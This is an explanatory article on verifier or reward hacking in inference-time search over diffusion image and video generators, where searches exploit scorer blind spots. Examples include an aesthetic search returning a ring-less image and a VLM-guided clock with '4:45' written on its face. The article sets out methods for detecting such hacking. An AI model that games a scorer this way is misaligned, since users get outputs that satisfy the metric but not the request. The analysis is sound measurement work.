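# Reward hacking in inference-time search for diffusion image and video generators

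## What is verifier hacking in image and video search?

Diffusion models make images or video clips by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. One prompt can produce results of varying quality, so an obvious way to get a good one is to generate many and keep the best. Doing this at scale requires a second model, the verifier, to score each candidate. The generator needs no retraining. Verifier hacking occurs when the score rises because of the verifier's errors and biases rather than because the output has improved.

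Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025) give a clear example in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*. They generated 390 images for the prompt "a metallic ring and a fluffy hat" and kept the one that scored highest on an aesthetic predictor, a model that rates visual appeal without seeing the prompt. That image was attractive but had no ring. When they used verifiers that compare the image with the prompt, the top-ranked images did include the ring but had badly drawn hands.

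Their generator, Infinity-2B, builds an image out of discrete tokens, from coarse to fine, rather than by diffusion, but the failure doesn't depend on that difference. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, ran the same kind of search on FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter diffusion-type generator, over 200 varied prompts. The average aesthetic score rose from 5.79 to 6.38, while CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its text, fell from 0.71 to 0.69.

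### From noise to image

To train a diffusion model, developers take a clean image x₀ and mix it with Gaussian noise ε in known proportions:

xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε

The mixture is all image at t = 0 and all noise at the last step, t = T. The network takes xₜ as input and learns to predict the ε that went into it.

Generation runs the other way. It starts from an array of random numbers, the initial noise. The network predicts the noise in it, and subtracting that prediction gives a clean-image estimate, x̂₀ = (xₜ − σₜε̂)/αₜ, which is a guess at the finished picture. Early on this guess is roughly an average over everything the picture might still become, so the sampler does not jump straight to it. It takes a short step instead. In DDIM, a common deterministic sampler that Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search*, set out alongside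 its stochastic counterpart, the step mixes the guess with the predicted noise at a slightly lower noise level:

xₜ₋₁ = αₜ₋₁x̂₀ + σₜ₋₁ε̂

Nothing on the right-hand side is random. Each partial image is computed from the one before, so the initial noise and the prompt together determine every pixel of the result. Samplers of this kind are called ODE samplers because they approximate the solution of an ordinary differential equation.

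A stochastic sampler, such as DDPM, draws the next partial image from a Gaussian distribution around the network's prediction. Its equation is a stochastic differential equation (SDE). In a notation where noise of strength σ simply adds to the image, Ma and colleagues give the pair as:

ODE: dx = −σ̇σ ∇ log p(x; σ) dt

SDE: dx = −2σ̇σ ∇ log p(x; σ) dt + √(2σ̇σ) dW

The term ∇ log p points in the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. The SDE weights this term twice as heavily as the ODE does and adds fresh noise, dW, at every step. The final image therefore depends on both the initial noise and the noise added later. Reusing all of that noise would reproduce the image, so the search is still over noises, but there are more of them to choose.

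### The verifier and the algorithm

Ma and colleagues divide any such search into a verifier and an algorithm. The verifier is a function that takes a finished image, and usually the prompt, and returns one number. The algorithm uses those numbers to decide which noises to try next and which to keep. Any verifier can be used with almost any algorithm. In verifier hacking, the search exploits the verifier's blind spots, and the algorithm determines how fast and how far it does so.

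They also tested the limiting case, in which the verifier is the same metric that judges the final result. Both metrics they used this way improved substantially as the search grew, and by those metrics there was nothing to hack. They present this only as a proof of concept, because nobody has such an oracle in practice. A computer can't directly calculate what a person wants from a picture, so every real verifier is an imperfect proxy for it.

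The simplest algorithm is best-of-N, which Ma and colleagues call random search. It draws N initial noises independently from the whole space of possible noises, turns each into a complete image, scores the images and keeps the highest-scoring one.

Zero-order search starts from one random noise, the pivot, and makes N variants at a fixed distance λ from it. It runs each variant through the ODE sampler, scores the result, makes the best variant the new pivot, and repeats. Ma and colleagues introduced it partly to reduce verifier hacking, since small moves from an ordinary starting point should take longer to reach samples the verifier overrates. But when they made λ large, the search again overfitted to the verifier's high-scoring region.

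Search over paths creates branches partway through denoising. It denoises N noise samples to an intermediate noise level, then makes M copies of each partial image and adds different noise to each copy. The sampler then removes more noise than was just added, so each round ends with less noise than it began with. Since most verifiers don't work on noisy images, the algorithm scores an estimate of each branch's clean image. It keeps the N highest-scoring branches and repeats until the noise is gone, then picks the highest-scoring of the N finished images.

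If the verifier is differentiable, the search can use gradients to optimize the initial noise. The method computes how the score would change with each number in the noise, by propagating derivatives back through the verifier and every denoising step, then adjusts the noise to raise the score. This uses a lot of memory and can push the noise away from anything a Gaussian would plausibly produce, so Ma and colleagues rescaled it after each update to the length that Gaussian noise normally has. In their ImageNet tests, the gradient version improved the score faster at first but showed no significant advantage over zero-order search as compute grew.

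Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) denoises a population of partial images, called particles, together. At intervals it scores each particle's clean-image estimate, turns the scores into weights, and replaces low-weight particles with copies of high-weight ones. Copying helps only if the copies then diverge, which requires a stochastic sampler. Under an ODE sampler, two copies of one particle stay identical, so Zhang and colleagues use a pruning variant there that removes weak particles and gives strong ones at most one successor. For the same reason, *Spectral Evolution Search* (Ye, Duan and colleagues, 2026) left SMC out of its FLUX.1-dev comparisons, which used a deterministic sampler.

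### What a search costs

One pass of the diffusion network over a partial image is one function evaluation, and the number of function evaluations (NFE) is the usual measure of search cost. FLUX.1-dev in Ma and colleagues' set-up takes 30 denoising steps per image, at one evaluation each. Best-of-N with 96 candidates therefore costs

96 × 30 = 2,880 NFEs,

which is the budget they gave each search on those 200 prompts, against 30 for a picture made without any search. Spent on zero-order search with two variants per round, the same budget pays for 48 rounds.

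The measure leaves out the verifier's running time, which can be substantial. Riise and colleagues timed CLIPScore at 14 milliseconds per image and a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model (a model that can answer questions about a picture) at 500 milliseconds, while generating the image took about 800. The measure also leaves out the backward pass of a gradient method, and Ma and colleagues put a gradient iteration at roughly three times the compute of a plain one. Counts are also not comparable across kinds of generator, since Infinity-2B, for example, finishes an image in 13 passes. Ye and colleagues instead count calls to the verifier and allow every algorithm 200 of them in their main comparison.

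The search budget is a rough measure of how strongly a search optimizes the verifier's score. More candidates mean more chances to find an image that the verifier overrates. With best-of-N, the expected top score grows only with the logarithm of the number of images, as Riise and colleagues found with up to 500 images per prompt. The measure is rough because a thousand function evaluations (NFEs) of gradient ascent may optimize the score more or less strongly than a thousand NFEs of random draws.

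### Three failures under one name

Ma and colleagues introduced the term "verifier hacking" by analogy with reward hacking in reinforcement learning, where a trained system collects reward without doing what its designers intended. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation* (2025) later described it as a search overfitting to the verifier's biases instead of producing better images. The definition in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), which is about training image generators, is stricter because it requires the score to rise while people judge the images to be worse.

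The choice between these definitions can change whether a result counts as hacking. When Ma and colleagues had a general-purpose language model grade the images from their aesthetic search, the average grade rose from 84.29 to 86.04 out of 100, even though the images matched the prompt less well. A language model's grades can't replace those of a panel of people, but this evidence suggests that the aesthetic search was hacking under the loose definition and quite possibly not under the strict one. For the user who asked for a ring, the missing ring is a failure under either definition. The term is also confusing because it covers three different kinds of damage.

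One form of verifier hacking is a trade-off between scores. The search improves what the verifier measures but worsens something it does not measure, as when visual appeal rises and fidelity to the prompt drops. Every image may still be a normal output of the generator. Whether the trade-off is bad depends on the user, so someone who wants an attractive wallpaper loses nothing.

Verifier hacking can also reduce variety across a set of images. Most verifiers score one image at a time, so fifty similar pictures of a husky can all score well. Ma and colleagues saw this loss of variety on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes, when they searched for images that a classifier would label with the most confidence. As the search grew, the individual images became more convincing, but the set covered less of the range of real photographs. This is a problem for someone building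 a synthetic training set, but not for someone who needs a single poster. SMC can also lose variety because repeated copying can leave a population descended from very few ancestors.

The remaining kind is damage to a single image, such as smeared texture or strange patterns, that is visible whatever the prompt was. Ye and colleagues attribute it to gradient methods such as direct noise optimization (DNO), which they say raise the score by adding fine, barely visible patterns until the texture collapses. They were arguing for their own gradient-free method, so their account of a rival needs outside support, but the mechanism is plausible. Zhang and colleagues note a similar problem with a related technique that nudges partial images along the verifier's gradient. Naive updates of this kind have produced adversarial samples, which are images that score well without having what the verifier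 is supposed to detect.

The papers' vocabulary makes it easy to confuse a loss of variety across a set of images with a loss of quality in individual images. Ma and colleagues use "mode collapse" for the first and "total collapse in sample quality" for the second. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), lists both visual degradation and diminished diversity as signs of reward hacking in visual generators. But a search can cause one without the other. Best-of-N can severely reduce a set's variety while every image in it stays sharp, and a gradient method can ruin an image in a single run, when there is no set to lose variety.

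### Search and fine-tuning

Much of what researchers know about reward hacking in image generators comes from fine-tuning, which uses the same scorers as search. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights so that high-scoring images become more likely for every later user and prompt. Search leaves the weights unchanged, so it requires extra compute for each prompt, and a search that ends in a hacked image doesn't change the generator used for the next prompt.

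Fine-tuning image generators against a reward has often led to reward hacking. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that reached high scores with unrealistic, artifact-heavy images under a wide range of rewards. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), models trained on human-preference scores repeated the same styles, colours and templates, and models trained on checkable criteria often simplified or omitted the background. A penalty for straying from the original model mostly delayed the hacking. Penalized and unpenalized runs showed much the same hacking once they reached the same reward.

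Ma and colleagues argue that search should avoid the worst verifier hacking because it doesn't change the network's weights. The network could have produced the selected images anyway, and search only changes which ones the user sees. This argument works well for best-of-N, where every candidate starts from ordinary random noise, but it is weaker for gradient-based noise optimization. That method also leaves the weights unchanged, but it can start from noise that random sampling would almost never produce.

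## What can the verifiers not see?

Image searches mostly rely on a few publicly available verifiers. What each one misses depends largely on its inputs and training data. Most of them start from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to turn a picture and its own caption into similar lists of numbers. The table follows the descriptions in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, by Ma and colleagues, and *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, by Xu (2026).

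| Verifier | Input | Built on | Training signal | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | Image only | A small network on top of CLIP's image features | People's ratings of how good images look | A predicted rating |
| CLIPScore | Image and prompt | CLIP | 400 million image–text pairs | Similarity between image and prompt |
| ImageReward | Image and prompt | BLIP, another image–text model | People's ratings and rankings for prompt match, looks and harmlessness | A preference score |
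| PickScore and HPS | Image and prompt | CLIP, fine-tuned | People's preferences between generated images | A preference score |
| VLM judge | Image and a written question | A general vision-language model | Broad image and text data, sometimes with extra training in grading | A grade, or the probability of "yes" |

The aesthetic predictor, CLIPScore, PickScore and HPS all use CLIP encoders, so all four scores are unlikely to reflect details that these encoders tend to lose.

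### The aesthetic predictor

The aesthetic predictor scores images without using the prompt. Ma and colleagues measured how this affects search results on T2I-CompBench, which checks whether images have the colours, textures, counts and layouts that the prompts specify. After an aesthetic search with 1,920 NFEs on FLUX.1-dev, the scores for colour, shape and number barely changed and spatial layout improved slightly, roughly as one would expect when a search ignores the prompt. But the texture score fell from 0.629 to 0.583, which suggests that the predictor favours certain surfaces whatever the prompt specifies.

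Ma and colleagues suspected that the predictor often favours highly stylized images, but an audit found mixed evidence. For *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) used the predictor to score about 330,000 images of artworks, and the highest ratings went to realistic landscapes, cityscapes and portraits. In their WikiArt sample, cityscapes had a median score of 5.97 and abstract paintings 4.94, and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. But the web images that scored above 6.5, a common threshold for high quality, included many from sites such as DeviantArt and Redbubble, where independent artists show and sell their work.

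The two findings are consistent if "stylized" means polished and picturesque rather than experimental. In the audit, paintings by Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris street scenes, had a median score of 7.09, against 5.51 for Picasso's. Taylor and colleagues traced the training ratings mainly to English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts, whose taste the predictor presumably reproduces. The audit did not test whether the same preference holds among candidates for a single prompt. If it does, a search for "an abstract painting" would tend to return the least abstract candidate.

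According to *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), the predictor also overrates anime and casual snapshots. The report gives a rank correlation of only 0.29 between the predictor's scores and ratings by the image generator's developers. The developers were presenting a rival scorer that they had fine-tuned on in-house ratings, so the low figure partly reflects a difference in taste between two groups of raters.

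The predictor's score also shifts with changes that have little to do with beauty. Xu took 210 real photographs of faces and lightened or darkened the skin in small steps, changing nothing else. The unaltered photographs scored near the top, and both lightening and darkening lowered the score. Changing the lightness of the rest of the picture by the same amount lowered the score about as much, so Xu concluded that the predictor was penalizing departures from the original pixels rather than particular skin tones.

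On 54 faces made with the generator SDXL, however, darker versions scored higher. Picking the best of four candidates shifted skin tone by 26 degrees on a standard scale of skin colour, or about one step on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale. The same selection on the real photographs produced a statistically insignificant shift of 0.2 degrees. Xu attributes the effect on generated faces to rendering and warns against reading it as a demographic preference. But the result on generated faces is the relevant one for search, because a search scores only generated images. The evidence comes from one generator and a small set of faces, but it shows how a bias can matter in search even if it doesn't appear on photographs.

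### CLIPScore and the preference models

CLIPScore has the opposite gap. It rewards images for matching the text and barely penalizes them for being ugly. When Ma and colleagues searched with it on 200 prompts, CLIPScore rose from 0.71 to 0.82 while the average aesthetic score fell from 5.79 to 5.68. The loss is small, and a language model grading the images still preferred them to images made without search.

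CLIPScore also measures prompt match fairly coarsely. On T2I-CompBench, searching with ImageReward scored higher than searching with CLIPScore in all six categories, including colour (0.830 against 0.801) and shape (0.627 against 0.572), even though these categories test prompt match, which is supposed to be CLIPScore's strength. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to CLIP's lack of finer criteria aligned with human preferences. CLIPScore's design probably contributes too, because it compares one summary of the whole image with one summary of the whole prompt, and a summary can record that a picture contains red, a cube and a ball without recording which object is red.

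ImageReward compares the image and the prompt in more detail, using cross-attention to relate parts of the image to words in the prompt. Its training data cover both how images look and how well they match the prompt. In Ma and colleagues' tests, it was the best single verifier. But in *Flash-BoN*, Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) used it to search with Wan 2.1, a smaller generator, and found that the selected images drifted towards one narrow style whatever the prompt. The images' average ImageReward score rose from 0.33 to about 1.22 within the first batch of candidates, then stayed flat for the rest of the 300-second search.

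Rawal and colleagues infer that ImageReward favors a narrow range of images early in the search and gives nearly identical scores to everything after that. The flat curve alone doesn't establish this, since it shows only that later candidates rarely score much higher than the best early ones. Their headline figure, a 270% improvement when ImageReward is used both to select and to evaluate the images, is also less dramatic than it sounds, because the starting score was close to zero. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, and the percentage depends on where it lies. The drift in style is more informative, though they support it with example images rather than a count.

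PickScore and HPS are CLIP models fine-tuned on people's choices between images. People often choose the more attractive image, and the training doesn't separate that reason from a better match with the prompt. Rawal and colleagues cite earlier findings that such broad preference models tend to favour attractive images even when those images deviate from the prompt. A user who asks for something ugly or harsh is therefore likely to get a prettier image than they wanted.

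Optimizing for these models' scores can also change who appears in a picture. Xu describes an audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) of images optimized for higher scores. Optimizing for PickScore raised the rate of sexual or otherwise unsafe images by 19% for female subjects and 7% for male ones. After optimization for ImageReward or HPS, more than 80% of Black subjects were classified as White. The audit covers reward-guided optimization in general, so its numbers may not carry over to plain best-of-N search, which can only pick from images the generator already produces.

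### Artefacts that the scores do not penalize

The missing ring is a mismatch with the prompt. Many bad images contain everything the prompt asks for but have visual flaws, such as a hand with too many fingers or two objects melted together. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* tested whether common verifiers penalize such flaws. The study concerns training, where the artefacts included warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. But one of its tests examined the verifiers on their own, and that result is also relevant to search.

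The test used 202 pairs of generated images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but human judges saw artefacts in only one. A verifier was correct if it gave the clean image the higher score, and a tie counted as half a correct answer.

| Verifier | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward (a VLM trained to grade images) | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
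| Grounding DINO (an object detector) | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM (a VLM trained to judge prompt match) | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |

HPS did about as well as chance. The aesthetic predictor did worse, tending to score the flawed image higher in these 202 pairs by a margin that would be unusual from luck alone. ImageReward did best of the six but still scored the flawed image higher in nearly a third of the pairs. The test did not include PickScore.

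Grounding DINO and ORM have middling accuracy for another reason. They seldom scored the flawed image higher, but they gave both images the same score in about 70% of the pairs. An object detector can detect a cow whether it has four legs or five. Searching with a verifier that scores both images the same leaves the rate of artefacts roughly unchanged, whereas a verifier that scores flawed images higher can raise it. The size of the increase depends on how often the generator makes such images and on whether the pairs in this small set are typical of its output.

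The same researchers built a verifier for this fault, a 7-billion-parameter VLM that answers one question about whether the image contains artefacts. It reached an accuracy of 0.80. An automatic procedure refined the question's wording on a small set of labelled examples. The first version was a single loose sentence about whether anything looked unrealistic, while a later one listed faults such as irregular lighting and blending errors and included an instruction to disregard intentional surrealism.

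### The clock at 4:45

A VLM judge can check almost anything a person can put into words, so its blind spots depend partly on the question. Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, turned yes/no questions into scores as follows. Before a VLM answers, it assigns a raw number, called a logit, to every word it might produce. They took the logits for "yes" and "no" and computed

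r = sigmoid(ℓ_yes − ℓ_no) = exp(ℓ_yes) / (exp(ℓ_yes) + exp(ℓ_no)).

The result is the probability of "yes" when "yes" and "no" are the only options. It varies smoothly between 0 and 1, so a search can follow its gradient.

At each denoising step, a network called a flow map predicts the finished image from the partial one. This prediction is much sharper than an ordinary clean-image estimate. The VLM scores the prediction, and the sampler nudges the partial image in the direction that raises the score. At intervals, the search keeps the best-scoring partial images and copies them.

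One search used the prompt "An analog clock showing exactly 4:45", a kind of request that image generators often get wrong. The VLM had to answer the question "Is the analog clock showing 4:45?" The search produced a clock with "4:45" written on its face and the hands in the wrong place, and the VLM gave it a high score.

Sabour and colleagues distinguish two ways for a search to exploit a VLM. It can find an adversarial example, which is an image the VLM misjudges, or it can satisfy the literal question without doing what the user wanted. They don't say which one the clock is, but it looks much more like the second, because a clock with "4:45" on its face does, in a sense, show 4:45. A more accurate VLM might have rejected the picture, but it might also have read the digits more reliably and accepted it.

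Their first remedy was a longer, stricter question that ruled out the known cheats. In their benchmark runs, they used a mild version, which asked whether the prompt was a correct caption and told the VLM to answer "no" if the image was blurry or pixelated. The approach worked when there were only a few loopholes to close. With four or more conditions, it was hard to tell what was affecting the score, and the search got stuck at local maxima, where the image was still wrong but no small change would raise its score.

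The second remedy was to ask several simple questions and add up the scores. For the clock, the three questions were whether the hour hand lay between 4 and 5, whether the minute hand was on the 9, and whether the second hand was on the 12.

This takes three VLM calls instead of one, but Sabour and colleagues found it more robust and used it for the correct clocks they show. They report no success rate for either remedy, so the comparison is based on their experience with the method.

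One good reason to think that several simple questions guide the search better than one compound question is that they give partial credit. Suppose a VLM is checking the three hands of a clock, and gives 0.9 when a condition holds and 0.1 when it doesn't. A single question that asks whether all three hands are right scores 0.1 until they all are, so the search gets no sign of progress until it has finished. The sum of three separate questions is 0.3 with no hands right, then 1.1, 1.9 and 2.7, so every hand that moves into place raises the score. Real VLMs don't behave this neatly, but their scores on a long compound question are plausibly somewhat flat too.

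The other reason is that the sub-questions are about the hands. Writing "4:45" on the face doesn't move the minute hand to 9, so the cheat that worked on the original question should score much lower. If an image still gets a high score for the wrong reason, a person can check the three answers to see which one caused it.

Splitting the question leaves other gaps. At 4:45 the hour hand should be three-quarters of the way from 4 to 5, but a hand just past 4 also satisfies the first question. None of the three questions rules out extra hands, misordered numerals or the written digits. Because the scores are summed, a strong score on one question can make up for a weak score on another. Every answer still comes from a VLM, so an adversarial image that fools it about one hand still gets a higher score. The method also requires someone to list in advance what makes an image correct, which is easy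 for a clock and much harder for "a melancholy street at dusk".

### Tied scores

Many search methods prompt a VLM for a whole-number grade instead of using the probability it assigns to "yes". Rawal and colleagues used grades from 1 to 10 and found that several candidates tied for the highest grade on more than 80% of prompts, and 20 or more tied on roughly 30%. The search must then pick among them at random or by an irrelevant rule, such as taking the first.

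Suppose a search makes 100 images and the best 20 all get a 9. A random pick from those 20 is, on average, at about the 90th percentile of the candidates. Picking the best of just 9 images would do as well if scores never tied, so most of the 100 images were wasted. Making 1,000 images wouldn't help either, since about 200 of them would then get a 9.

Tied grades are a different problem from verifier hacking. The choice among tied images is arbitrary but not biased, and a larger search merely stops improving the result. Both problems can occur together, because an image that the VLM overrates may be among those tied for the top grade.

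A verifier can avoid rounding to ten levels by using the probability of "yes" as its score. VQAScore, a common measure of prompt match, is the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked whether the image matches the description. But probabilities can bunch up too. Once the logit for "yes" is 5 above the logit for "no", the score is already 0.993, so the search can add at most 0.007. ORM also derives its score from answer probabilities, and it produced more ties in the artefact test than any other verifier in the table.

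To address this, Rawal and colleagues have the VLM compare images in pairs. Comparing every pair is slow, so they first grade each image separately and keep the better half. They then compare neighbours in the ranking, halve the group again and run a full tournament among those left. The results update each image's Elo rating, a system used to rank chess players. With 64 candidates, the default settings require 168 comparisons instead of the 2,016 needed to compare every pair.

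Breaking ties gives the search a finer ranking, which lets it optimize the VLM's judgement more strongly, including any bias in that judgement. This could in principle make hacking worse, but in the reported tests it seems to have done more good than harm. Adding the comparisons improved results on all three evaluation metrics, none of which was the VLM that made the selection.

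## How can hacking be told apart from real improvement?

A search selects images by their verifier score, so that score rises whether or not the images get better. It would rise even if the scores were random, because the highest of 64 random numbers is almost always higher than the first one drawn. Evidence of improvement therefore has to come from a held-out evaluator, meaning a scorer, benchmark or human panel that the search did not use.

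### Scoring with verifiers the search did not use

The usual test is cross-verifier evaluation. Researchers search with one verifier and score the selected images with several others. They do this at a series of budgets, starting with no search, and plot every score against the budget. Then they repeat the process with each of the other verifiers as the search target.

If the images are really improving, the held-out scores rise along with the verifier's score. If the search is hacking the verifier, the verifier's score rises while the held-out scores stall or fall. A fall is stronger evidence of hacking, since a held-out score can also stall because it is near its maximum or because many images tie for the top grade.

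Ma and colleagues judged each of their searches on FLUX.1-dev with the verifiers that search had not used. One search combined all three verifiers, leaving none to check it, so they added a language model as a neutral grader.

*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports a similar pattern in fine-tuning. The training reward and a held-out PickScore rose together at first. By the time PickScore stalled or fell, the training reward was fluctuating or had levelled off, so hacking can be under way even when the verifier's score has stopped rising. The hacking was visible in the images, where the model had started adding unrequested people and drifting towards an anime style.

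Plotting scores only against budget can make a weak search look safe. Suppose that, at the same budget, one method raises the verifier's score by 2 points and lowers prompt match by 1, while another raises the verifier's score by 1 and lowers prompt match by half a point. Both lose half a point of prompt match for every point gained, but the second looks safer because its total loss is smaller. Plotting a held-out score, such as prompt match, against the verifier's score shows that they lose it at the same rate. This plot also shows when two methods reach the same verifier score with images of different quality. *GDRO* (2026) found such differences in fine-tuned generators.

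*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* notes that stopping early limits the damage in fine-tuning without removing its cause. At inference time, stopping when an evaluator's score peaks also makes that evaluator part of the search, because its scores now help decide which images the user gets. Testing on fresh prompts corrects for a lucky choice of stopping point, but revealing a bias in the evaluator requires a different one.

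### How much should a held-out score rise?

A simple model gives a baseline. Take many candidates for one prompt and rescale the verifier's score V and the evaluator's score E so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

E = ρV + √(1 − ρ²) Z,

where Z is a standard normal variable independent of V. Best-of-N picks the candidate with the highest V, which tells it nothing about Z. On average, then, the evaluator's score rises by ρ times the expected maximum of N standard normals.

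| N | Rise in verifier's score | Rise in evaluator's score, ρ = 0.5 | Rise in evaluator's score, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.17 | 0.47 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 0.57 |

In this model, the held-out evaluator's score rises by the same fraction of the verifier's gain at every N. With any two imperfectly correlated scorers, the held-out score would rise more slowly than the verifier's, so a slower rise is not in itself a sign of hacking.

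Rawal and colleagues tested each of several verifiers against each of several evaluators. Gains were largest when the same scorer served as both verifier and evaluator. This held for HPSv3 (a newer version of HPS), with a 40% gain, and VQAScore, with a 26% gain, as well as for ImageReward. The model predicts that such matched pairs will show larger gains even without hacking.

The ImageReward curves allow a rough estimate of how strongly HPSv3 and VQAScore correlate with ImageReward. Searching with ImageReward raised the average ImageReward score from 0.33 to about 1.22, while searching with HPSv3 raised it only to 0.65 and searching with VQAScore to 0.59. Those gains are about 36% and 29% of the gain from searching with ImageReward itself. If the normal model held and the candidate pools were equally large, those percentages would be the correlations. They are positive but low, so most of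 what ImageReward selects for is something the other two don't measure.

If the held-out score falls, either it is negatively correlated with the search score (ρ < 0) or the two scores aren't jointly normal. The relevant correlation is among candidates for the same prompt, because the search chooses between those. Pooling images from many prompts can hide a negative correlation, since both scorers tend to give high scores on easy prompts and low scores on hard ones.

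A rare flaw is enough to make the normal model fail. If 2% of candidates have a defect that the verifier scores above everything else, the chance that at least one candidate has it is 8% at N = 4, 73% at N = 64, and 99% at N = 256. If the two scorers largely agree on the other 98%, the held-out score would rise at first, then fall as the search came to select a defective candidate almost every time. The correlation over a few hundred ordinary images could still be positive, so a clean result at N = 4 is weak evidence of one at N = 256.

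### When the evaluator shares the verifier's bias

Scores that rise together are good evidence only if the scorers make different mistakes. Suppose that

V = Q + B + e₁ and E = Q + B + e₂,

where Q is the image's true quality, B is a bias that both scorers have, and e₁ and e₂ are their separate errors. All four are independent and normal, with variance 1.

The verifier's score then has variance 3, so at N = 64 the selected image scores √3 × 2.34 ≈ 4.05 units above average. Quality, shared bias and the verifier's own error (e₁) each contribute a third of that, about 1.35. The evaluator doesn't share e₁, so its score rises by 2.70, only half of which is quality. Because the two scores rise in a fixed proportion at every budget, the plot would look like a clear case of real improvement.

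A larger shared bias increases the evaluator's gain but reduces the gain in quality. If B has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the evaluator's gain increases from 2.70 to 4.78 while the gain in quality drops from 1.35 to 0.96. The evaluator doesn't have to be free of bias, because one with an equally large bias unrelated to B would, on average, gain exactly as much as quality does.

These sizes are invented, but many published tests have the same structure. Ye and colleagues optimized one of five scorers at a time and checked the images with the other four. Their method generally beat rival searches on the scores it hadn't optimized, and they concluded that it was improving the images rather than exploiting the verifier. But all the scorers except ImageReward are built on CLIP, so a method that was better than its rivals at exploiting a weakness in CLIP could pass most of this test.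 They also present the results as bar charts rather than as curves over budget, so readers can't see whether a held-out score peaked at a smaller budget and then fell.

Agreement between two scores is weaker evidence of real improvement when both scorers share a backbone, but sharing one doesn't weaken the evidence from disagreement. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the aesthetic predictor and CLIPScore both used features from the same CLIP-L model, yet searching with either one lowered the other's score. This drop is more convincing than it would have been with unrelated scorers, because a shared bias would have pushed both scores up.

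Switching to a VLM doesn't guarantee independence either. Many VLMs contain an image encoder trained in much the same way as CLIP, and different human-preference models may reflect the same rater tastes even if their networks have nothing in common.

### When the same model selects and judges

If the verifier is also the evaluator, the two share every error. In the calculation above, the measured gain would be the full 4.05, but only a third of that would be real improvement in quality.

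Rawal and colleagues give an example with the prompt "a plate without a banana but with two apples". They took the image that each of several verifiers ranked highest and scored them all with ImageReward. The image that ImageReward had ranked highest received by far the highest score, even though it contained a banana.

If the verifiers were ranking the same candidates, the image selected by ImageReward was certain to have the highest ImageReward score, whatever it showed. The score is therefore no evidence that the search worked, and anyone who looks at the picture can see that it failed. The prompt contains the word "banana", so a scorer that handles "without" badly will probably count a banana in the image as a match.

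Using the same model to guide the search and score its results can also hide the loss of good images. Rawal and colleagues show valid images that an evaluator wrongly rejected. A search guided by that evaluator discards such images, and the evaluator's final score doesn't reflect the loss.

They recommend using a different model as the verifier. In their tests, general-purpose VLMs improved all the evaluation metrics by 6% to 14%, but never produced the largest gain on any of them. A modest gain on several metrics that the search didn't use is better evidence of real improvement than a large gain on the one it did. They also advise inspecting a representative sample by hand, especially when a new generator is paired with a much older reward model that may not be able to rank its images.

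### What each evaluator catches and misses

No single evaluator covers the trade-off between scores, the loss of variety and the damage to individual images.

| Evaluator | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Another reward model | Errors specific to the search verifier | Biases the two models share; loss of variety |
| Detector-based benchmark, such as GenEval | Missing objects, wrong counts, wrong positions | Malformed objects, style, requests outside the benchmark's fixed kinds of prompt |
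| VLM grader | Prompt errors and flaws that its question covers | Faults nobody asked about; small differences; images that fool VLMs |
| Human raters | Visible flaws and whether people prefer the result | Loss of variety, if they see one image at a time; small effects, if the panel is small |
| Precision | Images unlike any real ones | Loss of variety |
| Recall | Kinds of real image that the set no longer covers | Bad images, if the rest of the set covers enough |
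| FID | A shift in the whole set, including lost variety | Which kind of shift it was; whether an image matches its prompt |

Detector-based benchmarks give clear results, but only for a narrow set of properties. GenEval has 553 prompts that specify which objects should appear, how many, where and with what attributes. It would detect the missing ring, but an image can meet every condition and still be ugly. *GDRO* describes an extreme case from fine-tuning with a text-reading model as the reward. The reward reached its maximum of 1.0 because the lettering became easier to read, but the lettering also dominated the picture, which lost detail and matched the prompt less well. User studies and a VLM that graded prompt match, coherence and style revealed the problem.

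VLM graders can assess the whole image, but an average grade may not show which qualities improved. Ma and colleagues used a grader that averaged five ratings, each from 0 to 100. When they searched with their combined verifier, originality rose by about 8 points and visual quality by less than 1. Readers who care mainly about image quality would want to see those ratings separately.

Asking a judge to choose between two images avoids some of the problems with absolute grades. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses win rates as its main measure because hacking can inflate raw scores. One rival method, given the prompt "generate an image of a fly", produced a high-scoring picture that didn't show a fly. The paper's own method earned lower aesthetic scores than this rival but won more often against unsearched images, with GPT-4o as the judge. In the paper's human study, it won about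 80% of comparisons with rival methods. The human result makes it less likely that GPT-4o's preferences alone explain the wins, though an independent replication would be useful because the method's designers ran the study.

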